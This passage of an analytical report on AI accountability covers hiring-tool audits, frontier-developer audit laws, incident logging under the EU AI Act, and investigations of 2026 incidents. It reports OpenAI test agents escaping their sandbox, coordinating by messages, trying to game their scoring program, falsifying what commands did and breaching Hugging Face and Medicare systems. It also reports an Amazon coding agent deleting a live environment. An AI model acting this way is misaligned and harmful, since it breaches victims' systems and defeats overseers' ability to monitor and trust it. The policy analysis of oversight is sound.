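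The tester could plant more errors to shorten the test, but an overseer who sees a mistake every few minutes will probably stay more alert than she does at work. The result may not hold for another employer's staff or after the vendor updates the model, so the standard also has to specify how often to repeat the test.

Some errors have no agreed definition. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. Whoever designs the test therefore has to decide whether a score of 31 for an experienced older applicant is a mistake that the recruiter should have caught. Automation bias is hard to audit for a different reason. It is a tendency in a person's thinking, so an auditor can only infer it from that person's behavior.

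*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't control how much time the recruiter has. The draft European standard goes beyond a warning by including a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness. How much this achieves will depend on whether the final text requires tests under working conditions.

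Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by using an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. It would be safer to require at least a small test of every high-risk system and a larger one where a missed error could do serious harm.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

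The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. The law requires these ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity, but not for age or disability, so an audit would not have caught the five-point penalty for older applicants in Lyon. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 40% has to publish it but may keep using the tool. The published result could help an applicant who sues for discrimination.

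In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues tested the law by having 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

More than 5% of employers may have obeyed the law. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and the employer makes the initial decision about whether its tool does. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be breaking the law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also identifies this discretion as a reason for the law's limited effect. An employer whose audit turns out badly can use it to reconsider whether it needed an audit.

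A published ratio can mislead too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* notes that the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, which blurs the differences between jobs. Suppose a tool screens applicants for warehouse and office work:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 360 of 600 (60%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 75% |
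| Office | 60 of 400 (15%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 75% |
| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 95% |

The tool selects women at three quarters of the men's rate for each job, but the pooled rates are nearly equal because more women applied for the job that was easier to get.

The rules also do not settle how an auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability among the problems they met. Their firm, Eticas.ai, sells software for these audits, so they have relevant expertise but also a commercial interest.

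Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe inconsistent handling of complaints and little effort to look for violations without one. Relying on complaints was likely to miss most violations, because rejected applicants rarely know that a program scored them. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

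### Audits of frontier AI developers

In 2026 lawmakers turned to audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Until then, American state laws had mainly required these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

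Illinois went furthest with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. The act requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

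The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's offices, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These limits protect secrets that could be dangerous if they leaked. They also make it harder for the auditor to prove later what a document contained.

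The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no Illinois body has an explicit right to the full version. A bad report alone does not lead to a penalty. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own safety plan, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Because $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, publicity will probably deter these companies more than the fine.

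California's Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess developers' AI models. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity (CIO Dive, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency will run the scheme from January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An earlier version of the legislation would have created a commission to write the standards and set procedures for suspending an auditor's registration, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as groundwork for compulsory audits later.

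The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will develop the standards themselves in regular meetings.

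| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer or its vendor | Hiring data that they supply | They must publish it but may keep using the tool |
| Illinois | The developer | Whatever the audit reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | Publication with redactions, and possibly a lawsuit if the developer broke its own plan |
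| California | A developer that volunteers | Whatever the developer agrees to show | No favourable assessment, but no ban on releasing the model |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | The board committee has to see that the company fixes the problem |

Gaube and colleagues describe an outside overseer who can order a developer to retrain a system or can withdraw approval for its use. None of the four arrangements gives the auditor either power.

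### Do audits certify only paperwork?

The main reason for outside audits is that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own safety. In July 2026, OpenAI was surprised when agents it had built broke out of its security test. An outside auditor may question an assumption that staff no longer notice. She can also compare the company's documents with what its staff do, and a gap between the two is often the first sign of trouble. The Illinois auditor must assess whether the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for safety, the condition that sign-off most often lacks.

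Critics say that audits certify paperwork. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer that promises little can therefore get a good report easily, while one that promises more risks a public finding that it fell short, which gives it a reason to make its plan vaguer. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) adds that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. The law requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has agreed on such standards for the safety of frontier models.

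The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone while a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, repeatedly inspected its quality system on visits announced in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certification body has no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the implants themselves, though it must act on evidence that something is wrong. The AI Act belongs to the same family of EU product safety laws as the rules in that case.

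Companies also have legal reasons to keep an audit shallow. Cooley warns developers that a report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in court, and advises them to consider how legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential, might apply. For the public, the purpose of an audit is to produce a report that regulators can use. A state that wants frank reports could promise lower penalties for problems a developer finds through an audit and fixes promptly.

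The best evidence on how to improve audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, much as frontier developers will in Illinois. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

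These changes would remove the auditor's reason to please the client, but they would not solve the problem of missing standards, because judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to pay for administering its law, and it could use a similar fee to pay auditors that it chooses itself.

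## Finding out who answers after a failure

An outside auditor checks a company on a schedule, usually under terms the company has agreed to. After a failure, someone has to trace the harm back to the people whose decisions led to it, often using records that nobody designed for the purpose.

### Tracing an outcome to people

Suppose the traveller with the booking agent arrives in Lisbon and finds that her non-refundable room is in another town. An investigator would want five kinds of record:

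| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The traveller, the travel company and the developer, for the parts each wrote | Whether anyone told the agent where the conference was |
| Permissions | The travel company | Who allowed non-refundable bookings |
| Versions | The developer and the travel company | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour |
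| Actions | Each company whose agent or service took part | Which agent chose the town, and what it had read |
| Approvals | The travel company | Whether anyone approved the booking, and what the screen showed her |

The investigator puts the actions in order and looks for a limit that should have stopped the booking. She finds out who set that limit, or who decided not to have one, and what that person knew at the time. Then she reruns the same versions with one thing changed, to see whether a different decision would have prevented the mistake.

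One rerun proves little, because an agent may act differently each time. Suppose the agent picks the wrong town in 14 of 20 reruns, but in only one of 20 when the booking form requires a street address. Most of the risk then comes from the missing address field. Although only the traveller's signature is on the record, the travel company has more to explain than she does, because it designed the form.

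Even complete logs can miss an error. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that monitoring can record failures inside components but miss those at the boundaries between them. The booking agent's log might show that it asked for a room in "the Lisbon area", and the hotel agent's log might show that it found one. Each agent appears from its log to have done its job, but the mistake lies in what the booking agent left out of its request.

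The traveller may also struggle to get the records, because the company with the most to explain usually holds most of the evidence. Data protection law lets her ask for her own personal data, but probably not for the company's settings or the model's version history. A court could order the company to disclose those, but few people would sue over a €400 room.

### The AI Act's duties to log and report

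Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system has become risky or has changed substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in street camera footage. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

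The screening tool in Lyon has no such list. Its vendor could log every score without recording whether a recruiter looked at the application, which the rejected 56-year-old would most want to know. Authorities can demand the logs from the provider, but the provider generally has to keep them for only six months, and a pattern of discrimination may take longer to notice.

Article 73 covers reporting. Under the opening paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers four kinds of harm:

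- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Otherwise, the provider might fix the fault first, as is natural, and destroy the evidence.

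DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the definition for vague or undefined terms. The deadlines start only when a company learns of the incident, which gives a vendor another reason not to test its tool for bias.

The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems, so the article will probably have little effect before December 2027.

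Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Looking for causes and looking for fault

Air transport separates investigating an accident from deciding who was at fault. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Courts, police and licensing authorities deal with fault in their own proceedings.

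The separation exists mainly because investigators need people to talk. A mechanic who skipped a check can help prevent the next crash by explaining why, but she has good reason to stay silent if prosecutors can use her words against her. After a display aircraft crashed at Shoreham in England in 2015 and killed 11 people, police asked for the accident investigators' material. The High Court gave them the cockpit film but refused them the pilot's statements to the investigators. The film existed whatever the pilot chose to do, but handing over such statements might discourage future pilots from speaking.

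The two inquiries also have different purposes. After the Tempe crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was looking for anything that would have prevented the death, so it could list Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's poor oversight alongside the operator's inattention. Prosecutors had to decide whether a particular defendant had committed a crime.

An investigation that doesn't assign blame can still require people to cooperate. The NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony. It lets manufacturers and operators help establish the facts because they understand their equipment, but it writes the analysis itself. It cannot order changes, but when it makes a recommendation to the US transportation secretary, the secretary must say in writing within 90 days whether the department will adopt it.

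American law bars victims from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a damages claim, so they have to establish fault again, though they at least know what to look for.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

No equivalent of the NTSB investigates AI agents' failures yet, so most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies involved. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

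OpenAI's technical report of 26 August contains much evidence against the company. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were leaving each other messages, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems.

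Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They make it hard to treat the attack as a responsibility gap, because although nobody predicted exactly what the agents would do, people had seen them exceed their limits and had the power to stop the tests. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the messages between agents were. The staff who had the information were at least partly different people from the leaders who could have acted on it, which is a common form of the problem of many hands.

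The company's account of 27 June gives the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons. They may have had no rule telling them to stop a test, in which case whoever wrote the procedures has more to answer for. Or they may have worried about delaying the test, in which case whoever set the priorities does.

OpenAI also made changes. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. It now runs automated monitors over the written reasoning of models in training and testing, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If those staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company promised to decide who may pause or end a test. These measures respond directly to the decision of 27 June by making a pause the default when staff are unsure.

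OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but the company tested it after learning what to look for. An outsider would also want to know how many false alarms the monitors raise, because staff who get too many may start dismissing them, as users of Claude Code did with permission requests.

### What the outside investigators could check

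OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment.

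They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how an automated program scored their tests so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks have this problem. Some responsibility therefore falls on the people who chose those tasks and those who could have removed the impossible ones.

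The investigators had access that few outsiders get, but OpenAI controlled much of it:

- OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, so the unauthorised internet use in May fell outside it.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. Safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were all out of scope.
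- The researchers could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems. They could ask for data and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work.
- OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The researchers stated that, apart from redactions they point out, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

To check their data, the researchers took 100 messages at random and tried to match each one to an agent in their transcripts. They concluded that those agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, was much less complete. The researchers got the larger set only because OpenAI invited them back.

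In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also falsified what some commands appeared to do. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases. A log is therefore weak evidence if the agent can change it. Article 12 requires automatic records, and this suggests that companies should store them where the system cannot reach them.

No person could have read all the material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse most of it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers found that it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. A later inquiry should use one or more models from other developers and compare the results.

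This was less access than METR had called for after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the attack. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

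### The delay over Medicare

OpenAI searched for similar incidents and found a breach in Australia. On 19 June 2026, an agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Documents laid before parliament on 23 November show how long the news took to travel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

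| Stage | Time taken | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email until staff noticed it | Almost 36 hours | Services Australia, or OpenAI by telephoning |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies knew | Nine days | Services Australia, or OpenAI by telling them directly |

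The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox meant for tips from the public, although OpenAI had better contacts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister about a week earlier, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The meeting does not show that Altman knew about the breach at the time.

A five-day reporting rule like the EU's for general-purpose models would have shortened the second stage by at least 24 days. It would not have affected the first stage, because OpenAI did not yet know about the failure. Only monitoring the agent while it worked could have shortened that stage, so a reporting deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor.

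At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions about the delay. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

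His explanation is believable, since security researchers normally report a flaw to the people who can fix it. But OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw, so the company was also informing a victim, and a tip-off address is a poor choice for that.

The hearing comes closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than anything that followed the Hugging Face attack, because a named executive had to explain his company's conduct to people who could question and judge it. The committee's chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable". The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) that Altman declined to appear. An Australian committee would find it hard to compel someone who lives in another country to attend.

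Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify victims even when it knew only some of the facts, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Notification was still voluntary, which both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

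### When a contractor runs the test

Responsibility is harder to trace when another company helps run a test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later updated its public account to say that incidents involving Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models for developers, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Dubach defends such updates because a dated correction preserves a record of what a company knew and when. Calling the incidents separate shows which investigation they belong to, but not who is responsible for them.

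Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The word "misconfigured" describes a setting but doesn't identify who chose it or who should have checked it.

Suppose a developer supplies a model with its safeguards switched off, and a contractor builds a test network that should be isolated from the internet but mistakenly leaves a connection open. The contractor made the error, but the developer knew best what the model might do with that connection and could have tested the network before starting. If the developer keeps the model's transcripts and the contractor keeps the network logs, both may fail to notice that the model has left the test network. Jarmak describes this kind of boundary failure.

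The two companies can settle most of this in the contract. It should name who confirms that the network is closed, who watches both sets of records during the test, and who tells the victim. The developer and the contractor should each have a duty to notify the victim, so that the victim does not have to wait while they argue.

### Amazon and "user error"

Companies also dispute what counts as the cause. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had contributed to a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

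Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption affected one region and one service, which customers use to track their spending. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected its cloud business.

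The two accounts are partly compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action and a person can have given it more access than it should have had. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the interruption whatever the agent chose. But its argument doesn't show that the choice was reasonable, or that an engineer with the same access would have made it. To compare the agent with engineers, Amazon would have to know how often each deletes a working environment when a smaller repair would be enough.

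"User" is also an odd word here, because the user was Amazon. The company built the tool, employed the engineer and set up the system of permissions. It also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to blame something other than the tool. If readers take "user error" to mean one engineer's mistake, she could become a moral crumple zone. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the fault lay with the organisation instead.

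The action log, the permissions and any record of approval would probably settle the dispute. Amazon holds all three, and outsiders have no strong reason to demand them over such a small interruption.

### What only a legal power could establish

The inquiries that OpenAI led or invited did some things well. Within seven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, the public had a detailed account of what the agents did and why, whereas the NTSB took about 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. Outsiders could not have reconstructed the attack without OpenAI's data and staff, and the company published facts that embarrassed it.

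The outside team established much less about the people involved. Its terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and incident handling, so it did not cover why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. A body with legal powers could interview those staff and their managers, obtain the messages they sent that day and choose its own dates. It could also check claims for which a company's word is now the only evidence. Anthropic, for example, told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of the country's government websites, and the committee largely had to take this claim on trust.

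A formal demand can bring out facts that ministers have little reason to advertise. After a senator asked for the Medicare documents, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They revealed OpenAI's delays, but also that a government agency took nine days to pass on the news.

Official inquiries have had limited results so far. The Australian government held a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Without them, readers can't check whether the recommendations follow from the evidence. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, presented compulsory incident reporting as decided, but the review only recommended that the government "consider" it.

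Head Topics reported that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty. In the United States, Hugging Face did report a crime, but its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That is a problem for any prosecution that has to prove intent, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to do what they did.

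Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct. Under its existing offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, a company can be guilty when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI would make the trial about the precautions the developer took rather than what an agent or its developer intended, so a court would have to examine decisions like the one on 27 June.

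The government also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties, with legislation due in 2027. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. A pilot who reports her own unintentional violation to a confidential scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and the authorities learn about dangers before they cause a crash.

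Protecting the company may not be enough to make its staff speak freely, however. An engineer who talks to a regulator may give it the evidence to fine her employer, and she may lose her job for it. In Australia, a separate Transport Safety Bureau investigates the causes of air accidents. The bureau can compel answers, but courts cannot use its reports as evidence. Australia could handle serious AI incidents the same way and leave the penalties to the regulator.
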